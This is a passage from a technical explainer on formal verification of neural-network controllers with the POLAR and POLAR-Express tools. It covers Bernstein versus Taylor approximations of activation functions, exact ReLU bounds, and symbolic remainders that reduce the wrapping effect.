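The second step is the triangle inequality. Take any z in the range and let c_s be the midpoint of its segment, which is at most w/(2m) away. Then

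|p(z) − σ(z)| ≤ |p(z) − p(c_s)| + |p(c_s) − σ(c_s)| + |σ(c_s) − σ(z)|.

The middle term is a measured difference, so it is at most e. Each of the other two is the difference between one function's values at two points no more than w/(2m) apart, so each is at most L·w/(2m). The sum of the three is therefore at most e + L·w/m.

On [−2, 2] with 100 samples, the measured error for the order-3 polynomial is 0.213 and the allowance is 1·4/100 = 0.04, so ε is about 0.253.

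The allowance is larger than necessary for the usual activation functions. The sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so their average slopes lie between 0 and L, and so do the slopes of their Bernstein polynomials. The slope of the difference p − σ therefore lies between −L and L. The difference can change by at most L·w/(2m) over a distance of w/(2m), half the published allowance.

The allowance also depends on the choice of L. The largest slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, but POLAR only needs a constant valid on the pre-activation range. *ReachNN* gives formulas for this constant. If the range does not contain zero, the steepest point is the end closest to zero. For tanh on [1.5, 2.5], the slope at 1.5 is 0.181, so 100 samples add 0.0018 instead of the 0.01 they would add with L = 1.

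*POLAR* and Wang and colleagues cite ReachNN's proof of the bound for functions of several variables and note that one variable is a special case. The direct proof above is safer because ReachNN's proof assumes that a Bernstein polynomial in several variables keeps the function's Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance, which is not always true. For example, the function on the unit square that gives each point's distance to the nearer of (0, 0) and (1, 1) has Lipschitz constant 1. It equals 0 at those two corners and 1 at the other two, so its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x + y − 2xy. At the origin, that polynomial has slope 1 in both coordinate directions and slope √2 along the diagonal.

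Başcanbaz-Tunca and colleagues prove that a two-variable relative of the Bernstein polynomial preserves the Lipschitz constant, but they measure distance by adding up the coordinate differences. ReachNN's argument can be repaired by allowing the polynomial a Lipschitz constant of √n·L for n inputs, which multiplies the error bound by (1 + √n)/2. For one variable this factor is 1, so POLAR's bound is unaffected.

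### Which polynomial is closer

The table compares the two order-3 polynomials for tanh on ranges centred at zero. The Lagrange bounds use the exact maximum of the fourth derivative, so they are the tightest this method can give. The sampled bounds use m = 100 and the published allowance.

| Pre-activation range | Taylor, true error | Taylor, Lagrange bound | Bernstein, true error | Bernstein, sampled bound |
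|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 0.00004 | 0.00019 | 0.00078 | 0.0048 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.0038 | 0.0106 | 0.0109 | 0.0209 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.095 | 0.170 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| [−2, 2] | 1.63 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

On the narrowest range, the Taylor polynomial is about 19 times as accurate as the Bernstein polynomial, and its error bound is 25 times as tight. On the widest range, the Bernstein polynomial is almost eight times as accurate. The true errors are equal at a half-width of about 0.83. The error bounds, which POLAR has to use, are equal at about 0.7.

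The Taylor polynomial z − z³/3 matches the value and first three derivatives of tanh at zero, and happens to match the fourth as well, so halving a narrow range around zero divides the error by about 32. But matching derivatives at zero doesn't limit the error far from zero. At z = 2 the polynomial is −0.667, while tanh is 0.964.

The Bernstein polynomial uses values from the whole range, so it can't go wrong in this way. But it averages these values, which flattens the curve even where the function is almost straight. For tanh on a small range of half-width h, the resulting error is about 0.1h³, so halving the range divides the error by only 8.

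On narrow ranges, the sampling allowance adds to the difference between the Bernstein and Lagrange bounds. For [−0.2, 0.2], the allowance is 0.004, five times the error it is supposed to guard against. It would take about 500 samples to reduce the allowance to the size of that error. Even with unlimited samples, the Bernstein bound would not fall below 0.00078, four times the Lagrange bound.

The effect of raising the order depends on the approximation and the interval. On [−0.2, 0.2], going from order 3 to order 5 reduces the Taylor error from 0.00004 to less than 0.000001, but the Bernstein error only from 0.00078 to about 0.0005. On [−2, 2], the same change increases the Taylor error from 1.6 to 2.6. This is because the Taylor series of tanh at zero converges only for |z| below π/2, about 1.57, and adding terms makes the approximation worse beyond that point. For the sigmoid, the limit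 is π. *Univariate Bernstein Polynomials* states Sergei Bernstein's theorem that a Bernstein polynomial of high enough order approximates any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as required. The convergence is slow, however, and on [−2, 2] going from order 3 to order 5 reduces the Bernstein error only from 0.21 to 0.16.

Neither polynomial is the most accurate cubic over a wide range. The cubic 0.858z − 0.0997z³ stays within 0.046 of tanh throughout [−2, 2], making it more than four times as accurate as the Bernstein polynomial. Finding such a polynomial requires an optimisation for each range, and the sampling argument would then need a separate bound on its slope. A Bernstein polynomial requires k + 1 function evaluations, and its slope bound follows automatically from the activation's. This convenience seems to be its main advantage for smooth activations. For ReLU, it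 also lets Wang and colleagues bound the error exactly using convexity.

### When a tighter approximation gives a looser result

The next step substitutes the pre-activation's Taylor model into the polynomial, which adds further errors that depend on the polynomial's coefficients. The polynomial with the smaller ε therefore may not give the smaller final remainder.

*POLAR* describes the issue as the accuracy preservation problem. Suppose two Taylor models enclose the same activation function, and the first has the narrower remainder. If the same inner Taylor model is substituted into both, the result from the first does not always have the narrower remainder. The paper gives a counterexample for the sigmoid, using the following two enclosures.

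| | Polynomial | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.5 + 0.25z − 0.02083z³ | [−0.0000793, 0.000192] |
| Bernstein | 0.5 + 0.24855z − 0.004583z³ | [−0.000242, 0.000242] |

The paper does not label the polynomials, but the first is the order-3 Taylor polynomial at zero and the second matches the order-3 Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3]. The Taylor remainder is 0.00027 wide and the Bernstein remainder is 0.00048 wide, so the Taylor enclosure is tighter. (It could be much tighter still. The Taylor polynomial's true error on this range is only about 0.000005, so most of its remainder is slack from interval arithmetic.)

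The pre-activation has the Taylor model

z = 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1, with y in [−1, 1].

*POLAR* reports that, after substitution at order 3, the Taylor remainder is [−0.0466, 0.0477] and the Bernstein remainder is [−0.0253, 0.0253]. The Bernstein enclosure started out looser but ends up 46% narrower. Wang and colleagues repeat these numbers.

Applying the product rule by hand gives a much smaller difference. Both polynomials need z³, which takes two multiplications. Bounding the two terms in the polynomial part of z separately shows that this part lies in [−0.2, 0.1].

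For z², the polynomial part is 0.01y² − 0.02y³ + 0.01y⁴. The last term has degree 4 and moves into the remainder, where it contributes [0, 0.01]. The two cross terms contribute ±0.02 each and the square of ±0.1 contributes ±0.01, so the remainder of z² is [−0.05, 0.06].

Multiplying by z again leaves only 0.001y³ in the polynomial. The remainder of z³ has four parts:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
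|---|---|---|
| Remainder of z² times polynomial of z | [−0.05, 0.06]·[−0.2, 0.1] | [−0.012, 0.010] |
| Polynomial of z² times remainder of z | [−0.02, 0.03]·[−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.003, 0.003] |
| Product of the two remainders | [−0.05, 0.06]·[−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.006, 0.006] |
| Truncated terms | −0.003y⁴ + 0.002y⁵ | [−0.005, 0.002] |
| Total | | [−0.026, 0.021] |

The last step is to multiply by the coefficients of each polynomial and add its own remainder.

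| Source of error | Taylor | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficient times ±0.1 | ±0.02500 | ±0.02486 |
| Cubic coefficient times the remainder of z³ | [−0.00044, 0.00054] | [−0.00010, 0.00012] |
| The enclosure's own remainder | [−0.00008, 0.00019] | ±0.00024 |
| Total | [−0.0255, 0.0257] | [−0.0252, 0.0252] |

The order does reverse, so the counterexample is valid, but the Bernstein remainder is only about 1.6% narrower. The published Bernstein figure agrees closely with this calculation. The published Taylor figure, 0.0477, is almost twice the calculated value and is probably a mistake. The linear term contributes 0.025, so the cubic term and the enclosure's own remainder would have to contribute another 0.0227. But the cubic term never exceeds 0.0006 for z between −0.3 and 0.3, and the enclosure's remainder is below 0.0002.

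The reversal doesn't depend on the slack in the published Taylor remainder. Replacing both remainders with the polynomials' true errors gives widths of 0.0510 for the Taylor result and 0.0503 for the Bernstein result.

This happens because a polynomial with larger coefficients amplifies the incoming uncertainty more. Here the incoming remainder of ±0.1 is several hundred times larger than the approximation errors, so a slightly smaller slope and a much smaller cubic coefficient matter more than a slightly smaller ε. If the pre-activation is more precise, with a remainder of ±0.005, the same calculation gives 0.00300 for the Taylor polynomial and 0.00302 for the Bernstein polynomial, so the polynomial with the smaller ε gives the tighter result. At ±0.01, the Bernstein result is already the tighter one.

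On wide ranges the amplification can be much larger than in this example. The slope of z − z³/3 is 1 − z², which reaches −3 at the ends of [−2, 2]. A small error in a pre-activation near 2 can change the polynomial's value by three times as much, although the slope of tanh there is only 0.07. The slope of the Bernstein polynomial stays between 0 and 1 because it is an average of slopes of tanh. On this range, the Bernstein polynomial has both a smaller approximation error and less amplification.

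### Selecting after the substitution

Because ε alone does not determine which enclosure to use, *POLAR* modifies the base algorithm to construct both for each neuron, substitute the pre-activation's Taylor model into each, and keep the result with the smaller remainder. If the activation function is not differentiable on the pre-activation range, only the Bernstein enclosure is available. Both results are valid, so the final enclosure is correct whichever one is kept, but the choice can affect how tight it is.

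Comparing Taylor and Bernstein approximations requires a second substitution for every neuron. With many state variables, this substitution probably takes more computation than the extra approximation, which stays one-dimensional. How often POLAR chooses the Bernstein polynomial depends mostly on how wide the pre-activation ranges become.

The rule also does not account for later layers. It minimises the remainder of each neuron's output, but the accuracy preservation problem applies again at the next layer, where that output is part of the inner Taylor model. The two results also differ in their polynomial parts, and a polynomial with a larger range amplifies remainders more in later multiplications. Choosing the smaller remainder at one neuron could therefore lead to a larger remainder at the network's output. Testing every combination of choices would avoid this, but a controller with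 192 hidden neurons, such as the one for the rotating rigid body, has 2¹⁹² combinations.

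## Handling ReLU

The ReLU function, max(0, z), consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If a neuron's pre-activation range [a, b] lies on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation. The difficult neurons have a < 0 < b and may be on or off depending on the starting state. Taylor expansion fails for these neurons, and the sampled Bernstein bound is valid but loose. POLAR-Express replaces both with a bound that it computes exactly from a single value of the Bernstein polynomial.

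### Why the general methods do badly

Suppose ReLU's input z ranges over [−1, 2]. At the centre, 0.5, ReLU has slope 1 and all its higher derivatives are zero, so its first-order Taylor polynomial there is z. Raising the order doesn't change this polynomial, which gives −1 instead of 0 at z = −1.

The Lagrange remainder also fails for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it does not exist. A program that ignored that point would compute an error of zero for a polynomial that is wrong by up to 1, so its guarantee would be false. Tools that depend on Taylor expansion therefore have to exclude ReLU. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Verisig 2.0 and RINO accept only differentiable activation functions.

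The sampled Bernstein bound remains valid at the kink, because its proof uses only a limit on the slope. But take the order-3 Bernstein polynomial on [−1, 1], which for ReLU works out as

p(z) = 0.25(1 + z)².

With 100 samples, the largest measured difference is 0.245 and the allowance is 0.02, so the remainder is ±0.265. This interval is 0.53 wide, for a function whose values range only from 0 to 1.

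Most of this width is unnecessary. The polynomial p(z) is never below ReLU, so the upper half of the interval [−0.265, 0.265] covers errors that cannot occur. Taking more samples would not help much, because the remainder would still be ±0.25 even with infinitely many.

### The three cases

The POLAR-Express algorithm takes the range [a, b] and an order k, and returns a polynomial with a remainder.

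1. If a ≥ 0, return the polynomial z with remainder zero.
2. If b ≤ 0, return the polynomial 0 with remainder zero.
3. Otherwise, compute the order-k Bernstein polynomial p of ReLU on [a, b], and return p(z) − p(0)/2 with remainder ±p(0)/2.

In the first case, the neuron's output has the same Taylor model as its pre-activation, so nothing needs to be multiplied or truncated. In the second case, the output is exactly zero, so any uncertainty in the pre-activation disappears.

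On [−1, 1] at order 3, p(0) is 0.25, so the third case returns

0.125 + 0.5z + 0.25z², with remainder ±0.125.

This remainder is less than half as wide as the sampled one. In this example, about nine-tenths of the gain in precision comes from knowing which side of the function the polynomial is on. The rest comes from avoiding sampling, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give for the gain.

The choice of case depends on the computed range, which can be wider than the true one. Suppose a pre-activation is x₀ − x₀² − 0.5 with x₀ in [−1, 1]. It never exceeds −0.25, so the neuron is always off. But if the program bounds each term separately, it gets [−2.5, 0.5] and applies the third case. At order 2 it then returns a quadratic polynomial with a remainder of ±0.17 instead of zero with no remainder. A loose range can therefore cause more error with ReLU than with a smooth activation function.

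### Why the largest gap is at zero

The third case is valid if p(z) − ReLU(z) always lies between 0 and p(0). The proof needs two facts about Bernstein polynomials.

First, p is never below ReLU. The value p(z) is a weighted average of ReLU's values at k + 1 equally spaced points, with binomial weights. Let X be a point chosen at random with these weights as probabilities. Then X has mean z, and p(z) is the mean of ReLU(X). Since ReLU(X) is never less than 0 or X, its mean is at least 0 and at least z, so p(z) ≥ max(0, z) = ReLU(z).

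This is a special case of the general result that the Bernstein polynomials of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight) never lie below the function. *POLAR* cites Goodman, Oruç and Phillips for this result and for the fact that increasing the order never increases the value of such a polynomial at any point.

The second fact is that the slope of p lies between 0 and 1, because it is an average of slopes of ReLU.

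For z < 0, ReLU is zero, so the gap is p(z), which never decreases as z increases. For z > 0, the gap is p(z) − z, with slope p′(z) − 1, so it never increases. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals p(0). It is zero at both ends because p(a) = 0 and p(b) = b.

So ReLU(z) lies in p(z) + [−p(0), 0]. (The December 2022 version of *POLAR* prints this interval as [ε, 0] with ε = p(0), which is a sign error.) Moving the polynomial down by p(0)/2 centres the interval without changing its width. Centring helps later, because multiplying the centred remainder by a polynomial that ranges over [−c, c] gives an interval half as wide as multiplying the uncentred one would.

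Wang and colleagues prove the slope bound differently. Because p is itself convex, its slope is smallest at a and largest at b, so they check the slope only at those two points.

Wang and colleagues point out that part of the argument extends beyond ReLU, because a Bernstein polynomial lies on one side of any function that is convex or concave over the range. The sigmoid and tanh are convex below zero and concave above it, so a one-sided interval would also be valid for many neurons that use them. But smooth functions have no kink where the gap is known to be largest, so a program would still have to bound the gap by sampling or some other method. POLAR-Express uses the one-sided bound only for ReLU.

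### Order 1 and the parallel lines

At order 1 the Bernstein polynomial is the straight line from (a, 0) to (b, b):

p(z) = b(z − a)/(b − a), so p(0) = |a|b/(b − a).

The lower bound is the parallel line through the origin, bz/(b − a). ReLU lies between the two lines, and the vertical distance between them is |a|b/(b − a). This is the standard parallel-line relaxation of ReLU, which many network verifiers use to bound neurons with linear functions or zonotopes. The third case of the algorithm generalises this relaxation to curved bounds.

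The gap is 0.5 for [−1, 1] but only 0.091 for [−0.1, 1], because ReLU is nearly linear on a range that is mostly positive. For a given width, the gap is largest when the range is centred at zero.

### Error against order

The gap p(0) is the average of ReLU(X) when the average of X is zero. On [−1, 1], one can toss k fair coins and let X be the number of heads minus the number of tails, divided by k. For k = 4, X is positive only with three heads (X = 0.5, probability 4/16) or four (X = 1, probability 1/16), so

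p(0) = 0.5·4/16 + 1·1/16 = 0.1875.

For a general range, X has standard deviation √(|a|b/k). When k is large, X is roughly normally distributed, and the positive part of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s averages s/√(2π). Therefore

p(0) ≈ √(|a|b/(2πk)),

which is 1/√(2πk) on [−1, 1].

| Order k | p(0) on [−1, 1] | 1/√(2πk) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.399 | ±0.25 |
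| 2 | 0.25 | 0.282 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.230 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.199 | ±0.094 |
| 16 | 0.0982 | 0.0997 | ±0.049 |
| 64 | 0.0497 | 0.0499 | ±0.025 |

Halving the error requires about four times the order. When the range is centred at zero, each even order gives the same polynomial as the next odd order, so orders 2 and 3 are identical. When the range is not centred at zero, the improvement is smaller but steadier. On [−0.1, 1], raising the order from 1 to 4 reduces p(0) by 25%, to 0.068, compared with a 62.5% reduction on [−1, 1].

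Even these gains may not survive the rest of the calculation. The order-4 polynomial on [−1, 1] is

0.1875 + 0.5z + 0.375z² − 0.0625z⁴.

If z = x₀ and the Taylor models have order 3, the last term moves into the remainder and widens it by 0.0625, exactly the amount by which raising the polynomial's order from 2 to 4 had narrowed it.

The incoming remainder also affects the result. Suppose the pre-activation is 0.9x₀ ± 0.1, which again ranges over [−1, 1]. The table shows the remainder after substitution for Taylor models of order 2 or higher.

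| Polynomial for ReLU | Its own remainder | Added by the input remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, shifted | ±0.25 | ±0.05 | ±0.30 |
| Order 2, shifted | ±0.125 | ±0.0975 | ±0.2225 |
| Order 2, sampled bound | ±0.265 | ±0.0975 | ±0.3625 |

The order-2 polynomial is closer to ReLU, but it passes on about twice as much of the incoming error as the straight line. Order 4 would give a total error between about 0.22 and 0.24, depending on the sequence of multiplications, which is no real improvement on order 2. If the pre-activation were 0.5x₀ ± 0.5, the straight line would have a smaller total error than the order-2 polynomial, 0.50 against 0.56. The two totals are equal when the input remainder makes up about 29% of the range.

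This is the same accuracy preservation problem, but there is no Taylor polynomial to compare with here, and the published algorithm uses one fixed order. The algorithm could try order 1 alongside the chosen order, since substituting a straight line takes very little computation.

### What "tight" means

Wang and colleagues correctly describe the remainder as tight for every order, in the sense that no narrower interval would be valid for the chosen p, because the gap between p and ReLU takes every value from 0 to p(0). The claim does not mean that p is the best polynomial of its degree.

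At order 1 it is, after the shift. No other straight line stays within 0.25 of ReLU on [−1, 1]. At degree 2, however, the polynomial

0.0625 + 0.5z + 0.5z²

stays within 0.0625 of ReLU on the same range, half the Bernstein remainder of 0.125. Its error reaches +0.0625 and −0.0625 alternately at the five points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and by Chebyshev's criterion this means that no quadratic or cubic can do better. At degree 4 the best possible error is about 0.034, compared with 0.094 for the Bernstein polynomial. The difference keeps growing, since the best error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k rather than 1/√k.

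However, these better polynomials have steeper slopes. The slope of the quadratic above runs from −0.5 to 1.5, while that of the Bernstein quadratic stays between 0 and 1. Once the input remainder makes up more than about 13% of the range, the Bernstein quadratic gives the narrower result after substitution. The best polynomial would therefore help most with neurons whose input remainders are small relative to the range. It is also harder to compute for ranges that are not centred at zero.

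### When the method appeared

The March 2023 preprint and the journal version of *POLAR-Express* both list the ReLU method as a new feature compared with POLAR. But the December 2022 version of *POLAR* already contains the shifted polynomial and the same two lemmas, with the same proofs. According to that version, the method was first implemented for POLAR's entry in ARCH-COMP 2022, a friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks.

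POLAR was one of two newcomers among the four tools in the neural-network control category of ARCH-COMP 2022. The *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) attributes POLAR's handling of ReLU to univariate Bernstein approximation but does not give the shifted bound.

The accounts are compatible if "POLAR" in the later paper means the original prototype, which used the sampled bound for every activation function. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name which ReLU method produced a given result. POLAR's 2022 competition results come from the newer method, even though they predate the name POLAR-Express.

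### The effect on a benchmark

Wang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with Benchmark 5, a system with three state variables and a ReLU controller that has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The initial set is 0.02 wide in each direction, and the system should reach a target set after 10 control steps. With the same settings, POLAR took 7.1 seconds and POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds. The POLAR-Express flowpipes also look tighter in the published plot, although the paper doesn't give their widths.

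The new ReLU method is probably responsible for most of this difference. POLAR-Express also added multithreading, but the preprint by Wang and colleagues lists 1.8 seconds as the single-threaded time for this benchmark's controller. Using 12 threads increased the time to 2.4 seconds because of the overhead. Wang and colleagues also state that the single-threaded version is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU, which leaves few other changes that could explain the result.

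The time saved seems more likely to come from the exact cases than from less sampling. Over such a small initial set, most neurons probably stay on one side of zero, and for those POLAR-Express skips the slow step, the substitution into a higher-order polynomial. Less sampling can hardly account for the savings, because checking 300 neurons over 10 control steps with 100 samples per neuron takes 300,000 evaluations of a short polynomial, a small fraction of a second on a modern processor. Nobody has published a timing breakdown that would confirm where the savings come from.

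The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. The December 2022 version of *POLAR* reports 5 seconds for the same benchmark on a machine with the same processor specification, which would make the improvement 2.8-fold rather than 3.9-fold. The discrepancy could come from different settings or from the direct ReLU bound itself, which that version of the paper already describes.

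## Keeping remainders symbolic across layers

A better polynomial for an activation function reduces the error that a layer adds but does little about error from earlier layers. In the two-neuron network, nearly two thirds of the final remainder came from boxing the neurons' errors separately, which no choice of polynomial would have changed. POLAR therefore postpones the boxing by storing the linear maps that act on a remainder and multiplying them together before computing an interval.

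### The wrapping effect

The square box in which x and y both lie in [−1, 1] has radius (half its width) 1. The matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) sends (x, y) to (x + y, x − y), so it maps the box to a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The smallest box around the diamond has radius 2 and twice the diamond's area. Applying A to that box and enclosing the result in a box again gives radius 4.

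But applying A twice sends (x, y) to (2x, 2y), because A·A is twice the identity matrix, so the true image is a box of radius 2. The extra factor of 2 comes from points that the first boxing added. One of them is the corner (2, 2), which A reaches only from (2, 0), a point outside the original box. The second map sends that corner to (4, 0).

| Number of maps | Radius, boxing after every map | Radius, multiplying the matrices first |
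|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |

This growth is the wrapping effect. On a logarithmic scale, half of it in this example comes from the boxing rather than from A itself. Dividing A by √2 gives a map that preserves all lengths, but boxing after each of ten such maps still makes the square 32 times as wide.

Wang and colleagues point out that the polynomial part of a Taylor model keeps track of dependencies, but interval arithmetic computes the remainder, so the remainder still suffers from the wrapping effect at every layer. A network's weight matrices can't simply be multiplied together first, because there is a nonlinear activation between each pair. POLAR therefore splits each activation polynomial into a linear part, which allows the matrices to be multiplied first, and everything else.

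### Separating the linear part

Let the network's input have the Taylor model p(x₀) + I₁. For a given starting state, the true input is p(x₀) + e, where e is some error vector in the box I₁. The first layer computes the pre-activations W₁(p(x₀) + e) + b₁ and applies an activation polynomial to each. Write the vector of these polynomials as

s₁(z) = Q₁·z + h₁(z).

Q₁ is a diagonal matrix containing the linear coefficient of each neuron's polynomial. It is diagonal because each activation function takes only one number. The function h₁ contains the constants and all terms of degree two or more. Substituting the pre-activations gives the layer's output, apart from the approximation error of at most ε₁:

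Q₁W₁·e + Q₁(W₁·p(x₀) + b₁) + h₁(W₁(p(x₀) + e) + b₁).

The program leaves the first term alone, storing the matrix Q₁W₁ and the box I₁ without multiplying them. It computes the other two terms with ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic, using the interval I₁ in place of e, and adds the approximation error. The result is a polynomial q₁(x₀) and an interval J₁. The interval J₁ contains the effect of e on the nonlinear terms, the terms truncated for having too high a degree, and ±ε₁. The layer's output therefore lies in

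q₁(x₀) + J₁ + Q₁W₁·I₁.

The same error e occurs in the first term and inside h₁, and the calculation treats the two occurrences as unrelated. That can only enlarge the enclosure, so the result remains valid.

The second layer does the same with this longer expression. Its linear part Q₂W₂ acts on everything that came before, and its nonlinear part produces a new polynomial and a new interval J₂:

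q₂(x₀) + J₂ + Q₂W₂·J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁·I₁.

Writing G_i for the product Q_iW_i, the complete remainder after layer i is

J_i + G_i·J_{i−1} + G_iG_{i−1}·J_{i−2} + … + G_i⋯G₂·J₁ + G_i⋯G₁·I₁.

Each layer contributes one new interval, and every older interval is multiplied by its own product of matrices. Evaluating a term like G₂G₁·I₁ at the end gives the smallest valid interval for each neuron, as in a single affine step. Adding the terms loses no further precision, because each represents an independent error.

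The base algorithm passes the input error through the same matrices, but replaces every matrix entry with its absolute value. If r is the vector of half-widths of I₁, the base algorithm computes |G₂|·|G₁|·r, while the symbolic version computes |G₂G₁|·r. Each entry of G_i⋯G₁ is a sum over all routes from one input to one neuron, and each route contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. The symbolic version adds these contributions with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel, while the base algorithm adds their absolute values.

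A controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 64³, or 262,144, routes from each input to each output, and their contributions can cancel. If all activations have the same slope and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, each hidden layer of n neurons inflates the base algorithm's result by a factor of about √(2n/π). This factor is about 6.4 for one layer of 64 neurons and about 260 for three. Trained weights aren't independent, and the estimate ignores the nonlinear terms, so keeping remainders symbolic could help a real controller much less. The estimate still suggests that boxing loosens the bounds more in wide and deep networks than in the two-neuron example.

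A sum of boxes, each multiplied by a matrix, is a zonotope, so POLAR's enclosure is a polynomial plus a zonotope until the end of the network. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) also combines Taylor models and zonotopes, but by converting zonotopes of a special form into Taylor models and back.

### The algorithm and its running time

The program keeps two lists. The first holds one matrix product for each layer so far. Entry j is the product G_i⋯G_j, which carries an error from the input of layer j to the output of the current layer i. The second list holds the intervals J₁, J₂, and so on. At layer i, the program does the following.

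1. Evaluate the current remainder as an interval, and use it to find the range of every pre-activation.
2. Choose the activation polynomials and their error bounds.
3. Compute q_i and J_i from the nonlinear part.
4. Multiply every matrix in the first list by G_i from the left, then add G_i itself to the list.
5. Add up the products of stored matrices and intervals to get the new remainder, and add J_i to the second list.

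The program uses the interval from step 1 only as a range for the activation functions and as a value to substitute into the nonlinear terms. It keeps the matrices and boxes unevaluated for the next layer. A tighter remainder also narrows the pre-activation ranges, which makes the activation polynomials more accurate.

The program replaces the whole sum with a single interval per control input only after the output layer. The result is an ordinary Taylor model in the same format as the base algorithm's.

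*POLAR* and Wang and colleagues both define the second list in their text as holding the accumulated sums, but their pseudocode stores only each layer's new interval J_i. The pseudocode is right, because multiplying accumulated sums by the stored matrices would count the earlier errors more than once.

The running time grows with the square of the number of layers because layer i updates i − 1 older matrices. A network with M hidden layers and an output layer needs M(M + 1)/2 matrix products, which is 6 for three hidden layers and 21 for six. The base algorithm does a fixed amount of work per layer, so its running time grows linearly with M.

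The growth is quadratic because every layer needs its own interval for its range and nonlinear terms, and each interval requires a different set of products. Computing only the final remainder would take just one new product per layer, multiplying backwards from the output layer: G₄, then G₄G₃, then G₄G₃G₂, and so on.

The extra work is probably small for controllers of the usual depth. For the controller of the rotating rigid body, the six matrix products take about 340,000 multiplications. By comparison, multiplying two order-4 polynomials in six variables, with 210 terms each, can take 44,100, and each of the 192 hidden neurons needs several such products. Memory use is also modest, because there is one stored matrix per layer and none has more rows or columns than the widest layer has neurons. Most importantly, the errors do not become extra variables in the polynomials, which would greatly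 increase the number of possible terms.

### The two-neuron network again

The network u = tanh(y) − tanh(0.5y), with y = 0.2x₀ ± 0.01, shows the gain exactly. Both neurons use a cubic with linear coefficient 1, so Q₁ is the identity matrix. The stored part of the remainder is the first-layer weight column (1, 0.5) multiplied by the interval ±0.01.

The new interval J₁ contains only the effects of the cubic terms and the approximation errors. It is ±0.000475 for the first neuron and ±0.000054 for the second.

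The output layer has weights 1 and −1 and no activation function. Multiplying its weights by the stored column gives

1·1 + (−1)·0.5 = 0.5,

so the input error contributes (1 − 0.5)·0.01 = 0.005 to the output, a third of what it contributes in the base algorithm.

| Source of error | Base algorithm | Symbolic remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Input error through the linear terms | 0.0150 | 0.0050 |
| Input error through the cubic terms | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
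| Approximating tanh by a cubic | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total half-width | 0.0155 | 0.0055 |

The polynomial part is unchanged, so the output is now 0.1x₀ − 0.0023x₀³ ± 0.0055. At x₀ = 1 this gives [0.092, 0.103], compared with [0.082, 0.113] before. The network's true outputs run from 0.093 to 0.102, so the enclosure is only about a fifth wider than necessary. The remainder is also nearly as small as the ±0.0054 from approximating the whole network with one polynomial.

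### Errors that remain

Keeping remainders symbolic stops approximation and truncation errors from wrapping as they pass through later layers. It doesn't prevent new errors, which still enter J_i at full size.

The nonlinear terms are a more serious limit. They pass on part of the incoming error, and the program has to turn that part into an interval immediately because it can't store it as a matrix. In the two-neuron network, the pre-activations stay close to zero, where tanh is almost linear, so the cubic terms contribute little. On a wider range, the nonlinear terms can pass on most of the error. For example, in the order-3 Taylor polynomial for tanh on [0, 2], expanded around z = 1, the linear term passes on 0.42 times a small incoming error. At z = 0, the quadratic and cubic terms together pass on another 0.95 times the error.

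The split also depends on how one writes the polynomial. Expanding the same polynomial in powers of z instead of z − 1 gives a linear coefficient of about 1.37, although the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The remaining terms offset this with a slope as steep as −1.28, but the two contributions can't cancel within that neuron when they are treated as intervals. Both POLAR papers define Q_i as the matrix of linear coefficients without discussing this choice. Writing the polynomial around the centre of the range seems clearly better, since the nonlinear terms then have zero slope there.

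The published formula also converts to intervals earlier than necessary inside the nonlinear part. For the second layer, it evaluates Q₁W₁·I₁ as an interval and then multiplies by W₂. If the output neuron of the small network had its own tanh, the nonlinear part of that tanh would receive an error of ±0.0155, although a bound of ±0.0055 can be computed from the stored matrices. Evaluating W₂Q₁W₁·I₁ as a single product would avoid this but require some extra matrix multiplication.

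Results can be much better for ReLU networks, at least when every neuron is stable, meaning always on or always off. There are then no nonlinear terms, so all the J_i are zero and the program carries the input error through the entire network without loss until the final interval. A neuron that may be on or off adds new error. For the order-2 polynomial on [−1, 1], an incoming error of ±0.1 previously added 0.0975 to the remainder. The 0.05 from the linear term can now stay symbolic, but the 0.0475 from the quadratic term can't.

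The conversion to an interval at the network's output discards the relationship between the control input's error and the state's error. In the control loop where x becomes x + 0.5u, half of the state's error should cancel because the controller reacts to it. A symbolic remainder inside the network doesn't restore that cancellation, because the two errors are combined only after the network returns its result.

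### Origin in the analysis of differential equations

POLAR adapted this technique from a method for differential equations without neural networks. Chen and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2016) for systems with up to 30 state variables. Xin Chen is also an author of both POLAR papers.

A tool that follows a differential equation in short time steps has the same problem as one that follows a network layer by layer, because each step applies a map with a linear part to the previous set. For example, under x′ = y and y′ = −x, each point moves in a circle, so the true set of states rotates without changing size. Replacing the set with a bounding box after every step, at 100 steps per turn, makes it about 370 times as wide after one turn. With shorter steps, the factor grows toward e^(2π), or about 535.

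Chen and Sankaranarayanan approximate each time step with a Taylor polynomial, separate its linear part, and keep the product of the linear parts from all the steps. The sum in their method has the same form as POLAR's, with time steps in place of layers. Chen's 2015 doctoral thesis had already used symbolic remainders for linear differential equations, which have closed-form solutions. Their 2016 method extended the idea to nonlinear equations.

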